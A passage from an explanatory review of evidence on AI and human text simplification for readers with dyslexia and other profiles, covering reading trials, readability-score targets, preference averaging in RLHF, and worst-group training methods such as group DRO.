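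A fall that small could easily be due to chance. Most of the gains are uncertain too, because each subject had only about a sixth of the participants, so a typical interval should extend about six points either side of the estimate. But readers of the simplified biology and literature passages felt significantly more confident in their answers and found the task easier. A developer who looked only at ratings would have counted both subjects as successes.

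Guidroz and colleagues don't report which types of reader gained. They recorded age, education and confidence in English, but published results only for participants as a whole and by subject area. They don't list dyslexia among the details they recorded. They also excluded anyone who had studied the subject of the passages or didn't use English as their main language. Those exclusions make the results easier to interpret, but research on expertise reversal suggests that people who know a subject are the most likely to do worse when given extra help with it.

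The trial's results don't rule out harm to many individual readers. On a typical question, simplification could have caused anywhere from 0% to 44% of readers to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right. Readers did answer some questions less accurately after simplification, but Guidroz and colleagues say they would need a larger sample to tell whether the cause was distorted information or chance.

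### Readers who saw both versions

Eye-tracking research on human-written simplifications comes closer to measuring individual effects. In *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues analysed data from 180 adult native English speakers, who each read 27 original and 27 simplified paragraphs. The paragraphs came from 30 Guardian articles that staff at a language-teaching website had simplified. After each paragraph, the reader answered one question without looking back.

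Average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.4%, a gain of 2.3 points before rounding. Readers' eyes rested on each word for an average of 299 milliseconds, down from 311. Reading speed rose by only about 4%, but the simplified paragraphs were shorter, at 97 words instead of 120. Based on the published averages, a typical paragraph would take about 20 seconds to read instead of 26.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues also tested the change for each reader and each paragraph separately. The last column below shows the results expected if simplification had no effect and each test had the usual 5% false-positive rate, split evenly between improvements and declines.

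| What they tested | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Expected by chance in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation time per word, 180 readers | 76 (42%) | no count given | 4 or 5 |
| Comprehension, 180 readers | 4 (2%) | no count given | 4 or 5 |
| Fixation time per word, 162 paragraphs | 72 (44%) | 34 (21%) | 4 |
| Comprehension, 162 paragraphs | 7 (4%) | no count given | 4 |

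Only four readers' comprehension improved significantly, about as many as would by chance alone. Gruteke Klein and colleagues say that only 2% of participants improved, but the tests were too weak to show how many did. With 27 questions per version, a reader who normally scores 80% would need about six more correct answers for the gain to be significant. The average gain is good evidence that simplification helped some people, but it doesn't show which ones.

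The fixation result is much stronger, since 76 readers is far more than chance would produce. Of the other 104 readers, some gained a little, some didn't change and some slowed down. Gruteke Klein and colleagues plot every reader's change but don't say how many slowed significantly. The median change was a fall of 11.9 milliseconds per word, but the mean was a fall of only 8.5, which suggests that some readers slowed by a lot.

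### Weaker readers and regression to the mean

According to Gruteke Klein and colleagues, readers who understood the original paragraphs least gained the most comprehension from simplification. Scores on the originals had a strong negative correlation with gains, at −0.66. But the score on the originals is also used to calculate the gain, as in the first split in the chatbot study. If all 180 readers were equally able and simplification did nothing, regression to the mean would still produce a correlation of about −0.71. Real readers differ in ability, which reduces this effect, but it could still account for much of the result.

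Readers who were slower on the original paragraphs also had larger falls in fixation time (a correlation of 0.37 in size). This correlation is less suspect because a reader's speed over 27 paragraphs is much more stable than a score on 27 questions. The safest comparison uses self-reported weekly reading hours, which don't depend on results in the experiment. People who read less gained more, but the correlation was only 0.18, so reading hours explain about 3% of the variation in gains.

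None of this shows how readers with dyslexia would respond. The data included one person with mild dyslexia, one with a mild reading and writing impairment, and no one else with dyslexia or a language impairment. About three-quarters of the participants were university students.

### Paragraphs that took more effort

The 34 paragraphs with longer fixation times are direct evidence that some rewrites made reading harder, at least word by word. Chance alone would produce about four such paragraphs. Different groups of 30 people read the original and simplified versions of each paragraph, so some simplified versions may have had slower readers, but that is unlikely to explain so many.

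A reader can spend longer on each word and still finish sooner, because the average rewrite cut 19% of the words. Time per word would have to rise by about 23% before the rewrite took longer to read than the original. For someone who tires quickly, a shorter paragraph with slightly harder words could be an improvement.

Simplification tended to reduce fixation time more when the original had long, rare or unpredictable words, and when the rewrite replaced more of them. For comprehension, the size of the change mattered more than the difficulty of the original. These features explained only part of the variation between paragraphs. A tool that rewrites every paragraph by default will therefore change some that readers could already manage, which have less room to improve and the same risk of getting worse.

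### Second-language readers

Simplification eased reading more for people who had learned English as a second language than for native speakers. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, gave the same paragraphs to 278 adults with ten first languages. Their average fixation time fell by 32 milliseconds per word, compared with 12 for native speakers, and 69% of them were significantly faster, compared with 42% of native speakers. The 69% probably refers to fixation time, because the earlier paper gives 42% for fixation time and 22% for reading speed.

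The gap is a clear case of unequal gains in reading ease. It doesn't show whether either group contained people who lost.

Simplification may not ease every stage of reading. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, 37 second-language readers understood simplified texts better. They spent longer on the words during their first pass but less time rereading. Researchers who measured only the first pass would have concluded that simplification made reading harder.

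### Beginning readers with different skills

A classroom experiment in the south of France shows more about which skills matter. The researchers recruited 165 children aged seven or eight and tested their word reading, spelling, vocabulary, spoken comprehension, memory, reasoning and other skills. Each child then read 20 short texts on a tablet, sentence by sentence. Half were stories and half were about science, and the researchers had simplified half of each kind by hand.

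The children read the simplified texts faster, by about 44 milliseconds per word, and their share of correct answers was about 4 percentage points higher. Weaker readers gained more speed than stronger ones. On the science texts, comprehension also improved more for children with weaker reasoning and working memory. A similar pattern for weaker readers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Because the researchers measured these skills separately, regression to the mean can't explain the differences.

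Children with weak vocabulary and spoken comprehension did not gain more than the others. This is surprising, since easier words ought to help children who know fewer words, but the language tests were short and may have missed real differences. Or simplification may have helped mainly by making words easier to recognise, in which case it might suit someone with dyslexia whose spoken language is good.

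The gains were unequal, but the researchers report no group that did worse. The strongest readers answered more than 90% of questions correctly with the original texts, so they had little room to improve, but a large average loss among them would have been visible. The results are less informative about children who could barely read the texts. The researchers dropped about a fifth of the readings, largely because children had clicked through sentences too fast to have read them, and some of those children may have given up.

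### Readers with intellectual disabilities

The experiments with newspaper articles and French children tested human rewrites. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) compared human and machine versions of 12 German texts. The participants were 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without them. Intellectual disabilities affect reasoning and learning in general, not just reading.

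The human versions were easiest for both groups. The machine versions seemed slightly easier than the originals for people with intellectual disabilities but slightly harder for the control group. The evidence for these opposite effects is weak. An 80% interval for the control group's loss in comprehension only just excludes zero. The evidence is firmer that the control group read the machine versions more slowly than the originals, by about 10%.

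The comparison also leaves out one of the most serious faults of the machine versions: the system had dropped so much content that readers could no longer answer 9 of the 48 questions from the text. Säuberli and colleagues removed those questions from the machine results because "Information does not appear in the text" had become the correct answer, which would have given the system an unfair advantage. Removing them makes sense for comparing how clear the remaining text was, but a person who needed one of those nine facts would have been worse off with the rewrite, however easy it was to read. Säuberli and colleagues trained their system before current language models were available and expected newer ones to do better.

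Reading speed was a poor guide to whether simplification helped the people with intellectual disabilities. They seemed to read the original texts faster than the simplified ones, some at thousands of words per minute. Säuberli and colleagues think it more plausible that they were skipping the harder texts. Slower speeds on the simplified versions may therefore have been a good sign, because they suggest that people kept reading.

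### Word changes tested with readers with dyslexia

The trials that did recruit people with dyslexia are smaller, and most changed only individual words. In *Frequent Words Improve Readability and Short Words Improve Understandability*, Rello, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2013) tracked the eye movements of 23 Spanish speakers with dyslexia and 23 without. One experiment compared common and rare synonyms in 93-word news texts, and the other compared short and long synonyms in 33-word stories.

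People with dyslexia took 42.0 seconds to read a text with common words and 53.4 seconds to read one with rare words (p = 0.035). Their comprehension did not differ significantly. With short words they took 13.7 seconds, compared with 21.2 with long words, and their comprehension score was 88.6% instead of 65.9% (p = 0.022). These scores are consistent with each person answering only one question per story, which makes the gain of nearly 23 points less impressive. Rello and colleagues also suspect that one of the two stories was harder than the other.

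The effects were not significant for people without dyslexia, and Rello and colleagues describe the effect of common words as more pronounced in people with dyslexia. But the control group's reading times changed in the same direction, and the changes were close to significant (p = 0.077 for common words and 0.058 for short ones). A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other don't establish that the groups responded differently, so both may have gained.

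The experiment also created a larger difference in word frequency than most real tools would. Rello and colleagues chose some obscure synonyms, such as "morada", a word for "house" that is 67 times rarer than "casa". A tool that simplifies ordinary prose will find fewer such words to replace.

In *Simplify or Help?* (2013), Rello, Baeza-Yates and colleagues tested a working tool on articles from the Spanish edition of Scientific American. One version automatically replaced difficult words with simpler synonyms. Another kept the original text but highlighted difficult words and showed up to three synonyms when readers tapped one. The 47 participants with dyslexia rated the text with optional synonyms as easier to understand than both the original (p = 0.001) and the version with automatic replacements (p = 0.013).

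The 49 people without dyslexia rated the version with automatic replacements as harder to understand than any other, including the original. But neither tool significantly changed reading time, fixation time or comprehension, so the experiment doesn't show that optional synonyms improved comprehension or that automatic replacements reduced it. The automatic version changed only about 10% of the words, which may be too few to affect those measures.

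More extensive rewriting has had little testing with people who have dyslexia. In one French experiment, ten children with dyslexia read hand-simplified texts aloud faster and with fewer mistakes, and their comprehension didn't fall. Madjidi (2024) tested AI rewriting in *Generating dyslexia-friendly text using neural language models*. Madjidi trained language models from the GPT and T5 families on rewrites that students with dyslexia had checked, and added dictionaries of words that are hard to sound out or easy to confuse visually.

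Fourteen undergraduates with dyslexia read original and rewritten passages from a psychology textbook and a graduate admissions exam. They read the rewritten passages faster, especially after Madjidi refined the system, but results for comprehension and rated readability were mixed. The benefit varied from person to person. A trial with 14 people can't separate lasting differences between readers from ordinary variation between passages, so the rewriting may have left some readers worse off, but the trial doesn't establish that it did.

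### How a rewrite can hinder

Splitting a sentence can hide the connection between its ideas. "The pump failed because the valve froze" can become "The valve froze. The pump failed." A readability formula scores the second version as easier, but the reader now has to infer that one event caused the other. Experiments have found that removing words such as "therefore" slows reading and lowers comprehension, particularly in continuous prose. Readers with weak working memory or language comprehension may find this inference especially hard.

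Adding connecting words doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a Spanish experiment, neither extra connecting words nor more common vocabulary helped students with intellectual disabilities draw inferences from a text. The newspaper simplifications were more moderate. They had almost the same number of sentences per paragraph as the originals, but the average sentence was about four words shorter.

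A simpler word can also be the wrong one, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing and one that works in most sentences can sound odd in a particular phrase. The French researchers replaced "musketeers" with "soldiers", which is easier to read but less specific. They kept many scientific terms, such as "algae" and "oxygen", because these have no common equivalents. When a technical term does have an everyday substitute, a reader who knows the term may have to work out whether the substitute refers to the same thing.

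Keeping a difficult term and explaining it avoids that problem but makes the text longer. In the Google trial, the passage with the largest gain on any question describes a lung disease. The original has about 90 words and the simplified version about 115. Gemini kept the word "immunomodulatory" and explained that it refers to substances that control the immune system. A reader who didn't know the word could benefit a lot from the explanation. Someone who knows the biology but decodes slowly still has to get through the long word, and has to read more text overall.

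The same passage shows how easily a rewrite can change a fact. The original describes the disease as "increasingly recognized", which could just mean that doctors are getting better at diagnosing it. The simplified version changes this to "becoming more common". Readers did much better on a question about what happens to the lungs, but their answers could not reveal this error. People who rely on the rewrite are the least likely to check it against the original.

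Google's developers tried to prevent lost and altered information. Other Gemini models compared each rewrite with its original, claim by claim, and the developers used the results to choose better instructions for the simplifier. But an entirely missing claim lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while readability was scored from 1 to 10. A rewrite could therefore drop four claims and still score higher overall if it gained one point for readability. Guidroz and colleagues set these weights by judgement, and a reader who needs one of the missing claims might choose quite different ones.

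Some losses could take years to appear. People learn many words by reading, and dyslexia can already slow vocabulary growth because people who have it often read less. A tool that always replaces rare words removes some of their remaining chances to learn those words. But it could also expand their vocabulary if it encourages them to read far more. A trial that tests people only on the text in front of them would miss either effect. The French researchers suggested giving children simplified texts over a longer period to see whether their general comprehension improves.

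## What happens when a system is tuned to one average score

The experiments so far tested finished tools. Developers also use average scores while building a tool, to choose a letter spacing, a prompt or the internal settings of a language model. A setting that harms a few readers can end up in the product because it has the best average.

### Why a small group has little influence

To train a model, developers define a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does. For a reading tool it could be the share of questions that readers get wrong. Training adjusts the model in small steps to lower the average loss. With two reader profiles, the average is:

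average loss = (A's share of users × A's loss) + (B's share of users × B's loss)

However many groups there are, the average weights each one by its share of the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes this point about medical records, where patients are grouped by the combination of tests they had. Each group's weight depends on how often doctors ordered that combination, so a low average loss can hide poor results for patients with a rare one.

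If 80% of users have profile A and 20% have profile B, a one-point gain for A outweighs any loss for B of less than four points. If only 5% of users have profile B, a one-point gain for everyone else outweighs any loss for B of less than 19 points.

Suppose a developer must choose one of two settings for all users. The figures are invented and show the change in comprehension compared with the original text.

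| Setting | Profile A (80%) | Profile B (20%) | Average change | Change for the worse-off profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | +6 points | −4 points | +4.0 points | −4 points |
| M | +3 points | +2 points | +2.8 points | +2 points |

A developer who goes by the average score chooses L, while one who goes by the worse-off profile's score chooses M. Moving from L to M raises scores by six points for each reader with profile B and lowers them by three for each reader with profile A. L still has the higher average as long as profile B makes up less than a third of users.

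Worst-group performance usually means the score a group reaches, though, not how much that score has changed. In the earlier 1,000-reader example, suppose a third setting lowers profile A from 60% to 55% and raises profile B from 30% to 33%. A developer who wants the highest score for the weakest group would prefer this setting to M, which raises B only to 32%. But the third setting leaves the readers in profile A, four-fifths of the total, worse off than they were with the original text. To avoid harming either profile, the developer has to compare each one's score with its own score on the original text.

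The worst-group rule can also sacrifice a large gain for one profile to get a tiny gain for another. If another setting gave A ten points and B 1.9, a developer following the rule would still choose M, which gives A seven points less and B only a tenth of a point more. A developer could instead rule out any setting that leaves a profile worse off than it would be with the original text, then choose the setting with the best average from the rest.

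Speech recognition has a similar problem, which matters here because many people with dyslexia dictate instead of typing. Developers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Recognisers trained mostly on typical speech make more errors with people who stutter, people with dysarthria (poor control of the muscles used in speech) and people with aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain damage). In an invented example, these speakers supply 2% of the words in a test, and the error rate is 40% for them and 5% for everyone else. The overall error rate is then 5.7%, and halving the errors for these speakers would lower it by only 0.4 percentage points.

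### A readability score as the target

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* describes a news summariser with a target Flesch Reading Ease score of at least 90. If a summary scores lower, the system prompts GPT-4o to break up long sentences and replace difficult words, for up to four attempts. Of about 2,000 summaries, some 650 reached the target on the first attempt, and most reached it within four.

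The formula is:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Ordinary English prose has about 1.4 to 1.6 syllables per word (Ehara, 2026, *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*). At 1.4 syllables, even a text made of one-word sentences would score only about 87. A summary with ten-word sentences needs fewer than 1.27 syllables per word to reach the target of 90, so GPT-4o practically has to avoid longer words.

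That suits a reader who finds each extra syllable hard, but it may not suit someone with surface dyslexia, who can sound words out but struggles with irregular spellings. The formula rates "yacht" as easier than "fantastic" because it has one syllable instead of three, but this reader might find "fantastic" much easier. The formula also doesn't account for whether the reader has to remember something from an earlier sentence.

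Ehara gives another reason to doubt that such a target suits people with dyslexia. Ehara analysed several related formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, which combines the same two features into a US school grade. Ehara converted the weight on syllables into surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. With sentence length held fixed, one school grade corresponds to 0.18 more units of surprisal per word. Children's vocabulary grows by 0.16 units a year on the same scale, so a grade is roughly a year's worth of vocabulary. Their reading speed grows several times faster, and Ehara concludes that the grade does not track fluency. Slow reading is one of the main signs of dyslexia, so a high readability score may be a poor guide to whether a text will be easier for someone who knows the words but reads them slowly.

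The study did not test the GPT-4o summaries on any readers, with or without dyslexia. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that a system tuned for average readability "could in edge cases hinder" some users. The concern about the design is reasonable, but the study has no evidence that this happened.

A program also scored meaning, by comparing each summary with a reference summary written by the researchers, who wrote the prompts too. The researchers then averaged the readability and meaning scores, both supposedly on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's sample summary scores 0.88 on each, but the highest average reported for the whole dataset is 0.73. The researchers may have used a different scale for meaning in the main analysis, so it is hard to tell how much meaning the summaries lost.

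*Beyond Simplification* shows that a single target can be badly misleading even when people with dyslexia test the output. In its pilot, adults with dyslexia read exam-style excerpts in one of six versions, with 20 people per version for each excerpt. The table gives average results for four versions of the first excerpt.

| Version | Time | Correct answers | Effort, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 294 seconds | 66% | 6.4 |
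| Older neural simplifier | 69 seconds | 18% | 6.7 |
| Commercial dyslexia tool | 95 seconds | 62% | 1.5 |
| The researchers' system, DFT-GEN | 168 seconds | 96% | 1.3 |

A developer who tuned for speed would have chosen the version that left people unable to answer most of the questions. One who tuned for effort alone would have seen little difference between the commercial tool and DFT-GEN, despite a gap of 34 percentage points in correct answers.

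DFT-GEN's developers screened rewrites with a score that drops to zero, however easy the wording, if a rewrite loses more than 30% of the content, changes the task, gives away an answer or has unsafe formatting. The score correlated strongly with accuracy in the pilot (0.90), but the researchers calculated this from 12 averages, one for each version of each excerpt. The correlation shows that the score can rank versions for the group as a whole. The pilot reports no results by reader profile, so the score could still rank versions wrongly for some readers.

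### Predicted eye movements as the target

A system can also be tuned to how people read instead of to a formula. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) built a system that steers a language model towards words that a second model predicts people will read quickly. The second model, trained on the eye movements of 107 native English speakers, predicts first-pass reading time, which is how long the eyes stay on a word before leaving it for the first time.

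The language model proposes likely next words or parts of words, and the system scores the top eight candidates:

total score = log probability of the text so far + gaze weight × predicted reading time

A negative gaze weight favours text that people are expected to read quickly, a positive one favours text they are expected to read slowly, and zero turns the steering off. The stories sometimes became repetitive when the weight went beyond about 3 in either direction.

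Twelve native and 12 non-native speakers then each read six short stories, two at each of three weights (−2, 0 and +2). Reading times changed in the intended direction in both groups, but the system was better at making text harder than easier. After the researchers controlled for word length and how widely known each word is, the easier setting no longer had a significant effect in either group. The gaze model captured little beyond these features. It explained 35.5% of the variation in reading times on new texts, compared with 31.4% for a simple calculation from word length and frequency.

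The gaze target therefore rewards much the same word choices as a readability formula, though it differs on sentence length. As the researchers lowered the gaze weight, words tended to become shorter and more common, but sentences became longer and the texts had more words overall. First-pass reading time misses much of the difficulty of a long sentence, because that difficulty often appears later, when a reader goes back to reread. Someone with weak working memory could find the "easier" text harder to follow. This is only a possibility, since the study did not measure working memory and its one multiple-choice question per story only checked that people were paying attention.

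The target represents the typical native reader in the training data. The researchers did not recruit people who need accessible text and did not claim that the method helps them. They suggest training the gaze model on another group if enough eye-tracking data exists. A model trained on people with dyslexia would fit that group better, but it would still predict an average over readers who slow down for different reasons.

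### Pooled ratings as the target

Most chatbots learn partly from human ratings, through a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the preferred answers, and developers then tune the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that everyone shares one set of preferences:

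probability of preferring answer 1 = σ(reward of answer 1 − reward of answer 2)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, with a difference of zero giving 50%. Suppose 80% of raters have profile A and the rest have profile B. If 75% of raters with profile A and 10% of those with profile B prefer a long explanation to a short one, then 62% of all raters prefer the long one (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10). The long explanation therefore gets the higher reward, and tuning pushes the chatbot towards long explanations for everyone. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the push but does not change its direction.

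Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise answers, detailed answers, and technical, formal answers. A single reward model matched the best-served group's choices 56.2% of the time, but matched the other groups' choices only 41.2% and 40.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each, the match rate rose to between 63.5% and 73.1%.

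Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that majority preferences dominate, and they label the best-served group the "majority". But they assigned 20 raters to each group, so group size can't explain the result. The result fits a simpler explanation, that one reward model cannot represent conflicting preferences. The gap between groups is also uncertain. They tested on a quarter of the raters, which gives roughly 80 comparisons per group, so a 16-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

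The simulated raters had no reading difficulties, and nobody's comprehension depended on their ratings. Even real raters with dyslexia would supply only preferences, which are a poor guide to comprehension. A reward model could learn each profile's preferences perfectly and still steer some of those readers towards text they understand less well.

### Audiences that researchers treat as one

In *On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification*, Gooding (2022) argues that researchers make a similar mistake before they choose any target. Papers on simplification often open with a list of people it could help, such as children, second-language readers, people with little education and people with dyslexia or aphasia. Readers may conclude that one general-purpose system suits all of these groups. Gooding cites evidence that simplification may not work for second-language learners and that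 automatic systems could not make text easy enough for children.

Gooding looked at four papers from 2021 that named such audiences. Two used only automatic scores, and the other two added judgements from three or five workers. None of the four is listed as having tested its system with the people it named. Four papers are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate how a claim about people with disabilities can rest on a score obtained without involving them.

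The citations in these lists can also mislead. Researchers often cite the Spanish experiment with optional synonyms as evidence that simplification helps people with dyslexia. Gooding points out that the experiment favoured showing synonyms while leaving the original word in place, though only in readers' ratings. Two papers cited for people with aphasia only proposed a system, with tests planned for later.

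Gooding recommends that researchers either describe their system as general-purpose, or explain which methods suit which audience and test the system with the people they name. A defender of the usual practice could reply that a general method has to exist before anyone can adapt it, and that recruiting people with a disability for every small improvement would be slow and costly. Gooding's first option allows for this, as long as researchers don't justify their work by citing an audience they have no evidence about.

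The advice applies within dyslexia as well. The GPT-4o summariser names only one audience, but it gives that whole audience the same target.

### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group does worst:

choose the model that minimises max(A's loss, B's loss, …)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to do this for large models. The training program keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

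- It takes an example from one group and calculates the model's loss on it.
- It raises that group's weight by an amount that depends on the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
- It adjusts the model to reduce the loss, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.3 and 0.7. After one round with fairly fast updates, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. Regardless of how many people are in each group, the second group's weight keeps growing until its loss falls to the level of the first or the model can't improve it any further.

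Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks, none of them related to reading support. In the first, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually indicated the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds on land. The other two tasks were judging hair colour, where blond men were rare, and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

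| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The worst-served groups gained 11 to 41 percentage points, while the average fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Giving rare groups more weight from the start worked nearly as well on the two image tasks. On the sentence pairs, it left the worst group at 64.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

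At first, group DRO made little or no difference on two of the three tasks. A large model can memorise its training examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves group DRO with no high-loss group to prioritise. The model still does badly on new examples from the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large internal values in the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that a low training loss for a minority does not guarantee good results for it later.

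To use group DRO for reading support, developers would need each reader's measured outcome and profile label. They can't apply it to a readability score, because a text's score is the same for every reader, so no group ever has a higher loss. The standard version weights groups by their loss, so the slowest readers could get most of the weight even if no setting helped them much. Using the change in each profile's outcome from the original text would avoid this.

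### Methods that need no group labels

Developers often have no labels for readers' profiles, but some methods can train a model without them. One, CVaR-DRO, minimises the average loss over the worst-scoring examples, say the worst 20%, whichever readers they come from. It resembles Kallus's measure of harm to the worst-affected readers, but ranks people by how badly they do rather than by how much the tool changed their result. Another, Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds the examples it got wrong and trains again with extra copies of them.

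*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with a new one, MARLA. MARLA starts from an ordinary model and gives more weight to examples where that model assigned a low probability to the right answer. It looks for patterns that those examples share in the model's internal representation, then learns a small correction limited to those patterns. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group when the researchers used no group labels in training or tuning.

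| Data | Ordinary training | CVaR-DRO | Just Train Twice | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 93.3% | 88.7% | 67.2% | 94.2% |
| Intensive-care patients | 72.1% | 38.3% | 72.1% | 78.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 50.2% | 60.4% | 75.3% |
| Bird photographs | 69.1% | 75.5% | 71.2% | 90.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 57.6% | 60.2% | 48.3% | 82.8% |
| Online comments | 63.2% | 62.9% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
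| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 48.2% | 65.1% | 69.7% |

CVaR-DRO and Just Train Twice each did worse than ordinary training on four of the seven datasets. They do much better when researchers have group labels for tuning, which roughly doubled CVaR-DRO's score on the intensive-care data, to 76.2%. MARLA beat ordinary training on all seven datasets, though its gain on the heart data was within the variation between runs. MARLA's average accuracy was usually similar or higher, but on chest X-rays it fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

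All these methods assume that the examples on which a model performs poorly point to a group it serves badly. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when labels are wrong. In reading data, it would often fail by chance too. Without many results from each person, a method that learns from single failures can't distinguish a reader whom the tool regularly hinders from one who had a bad day.

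### Missing, mislabelled and very small groups

Group labels can also give false security if they leave out a profile that matters. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any set of groups includes at least one whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training is already among the best solutions for the remaining groups, so the robust method need not improve on it, or the robust method can produce a model that serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training would. The proof doesn't show that every omitted group suffers, but a developer who labelled readers only by phoneme decoding would have no protection for readers with weak working memory.

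Their experiments with incomplete labels had mixed results. On chest X-rays, group DRO used labels for race but not gender, and accuracy for the lowest-scoring combination of race and gender was still 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. On the heart data, they tuned CVaR-DRO using age groups alone, and its accuracy for the lowest-scoring combination of age and sex was 47.5%, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training.

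Mislabelling can hide a loss. In the two-setting example, suppose a screening test puts 20% of each profile in the wrong group. Of 1,000 readers, 320 are then labelled "profile B", but only 160 of them actually have that profile. With setting L, those 160 lose four points each and the other 160 gain six, so the labelled group gains one point on average and a developer checking for group losses would find none. A developer using the worst-group rule would still choose M, because it gives the labelled group an average gain of 2.5 points. Errors on this scale are realistic, given how often a dyslexia diagnosis changes within a year.

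Some evidence suggests that worst-group training can tolerate imperfect labels. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO kept its high worst-group accuracy in extra experiments with imperfectly specified groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) found that worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in part of its data were wrong. But those labels were the answers the model was learning to predict, such as the kind of bird in a photograph, and the method still relied on a separate set of examples with accurate group labels. The result therefore does not show that developers can use unreliable reader profiles.

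Very small groups cause a different problem. In the bird experiment, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new photographs than on the training ones, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's loss, which increased the loss most for the smallest groups. This raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When the constant was too large, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

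### Preference training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF applies the worst-group idea to human ratings. Developers divide raters into groups, train a reward model for each, and tune the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is least satisfied. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that this works poorly when the least satisfied group is also small. That group's reward model has few ratings to learn from, so developers end up tuning the chatbot towards a poor estimate of what the group wants.

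They showed this with a small language model that completed film reviews. The simulated majority wanted concise reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were both concise and positive. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's average score was 0.673 when the group supplied 20% of the data and 0.590 when it supplied 1%. A model tuned with the groups' true preferences scored 0.808.

The researchers' method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's ratings to learn which features of an answer matter to people. It uses each group's ratings only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. With this method, the minority's score was 0.725 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.687 when it supplied 1%. On a second task, solving maths problems, the method did better for minorities of 10% or less but worse for those of 15% and 20%. In both tasks the researchers gave the two groups a preference in common,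 and the method relies on such shared preferences.

If about 7% of children have dyslexia, they would fall in the range where separate reward models perform poorly, and the group with any single profile within dyslexia would be smaller still. Sharing data across groups could help with preferences most readers share, such as accurate answers. It would help less where readers with different profiles want opposite things, which is where pooling does the most damage.

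In a common form of RLHF, a chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the batch average. Wang and Peters (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change this step by comparing each reward with past rewards from the same preference group, so that one group's scoring habits don't outweigh another's. Their method learned faster and earned higher rewards than the standard one.

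The other method skips the reward model, learns directly from people's choices and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The survey *RLHF* (2025) reports that it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% without lowering the average. A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean the worst-served group gained, because the gap also shrinks if the best-served group loses.

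## Finding the readers who do worse

A developer who wants to train for the worst-served reader profile must first identify it. If researchers measure profiles before a trial, they can compare them directly. If they don't know which traits matter, they need more data and a method for searching it. To estimate the effect on one person, they need many measurements from that person.

### Comparing profiles chosen in advance

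The easiest step is to publish the average effect for each profile beside the overall average. Many researchers then test each profile separately and, if only one result is significant, conclude that the support works only for that profile. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) simulated trials in which a treatment had the same effect in two subgroups. Separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on whether the treatment had an overall effect. A formal interaction test, which compares the two subgroup effects directly, wrongly found a difference in 5% of cases, the intended rate.

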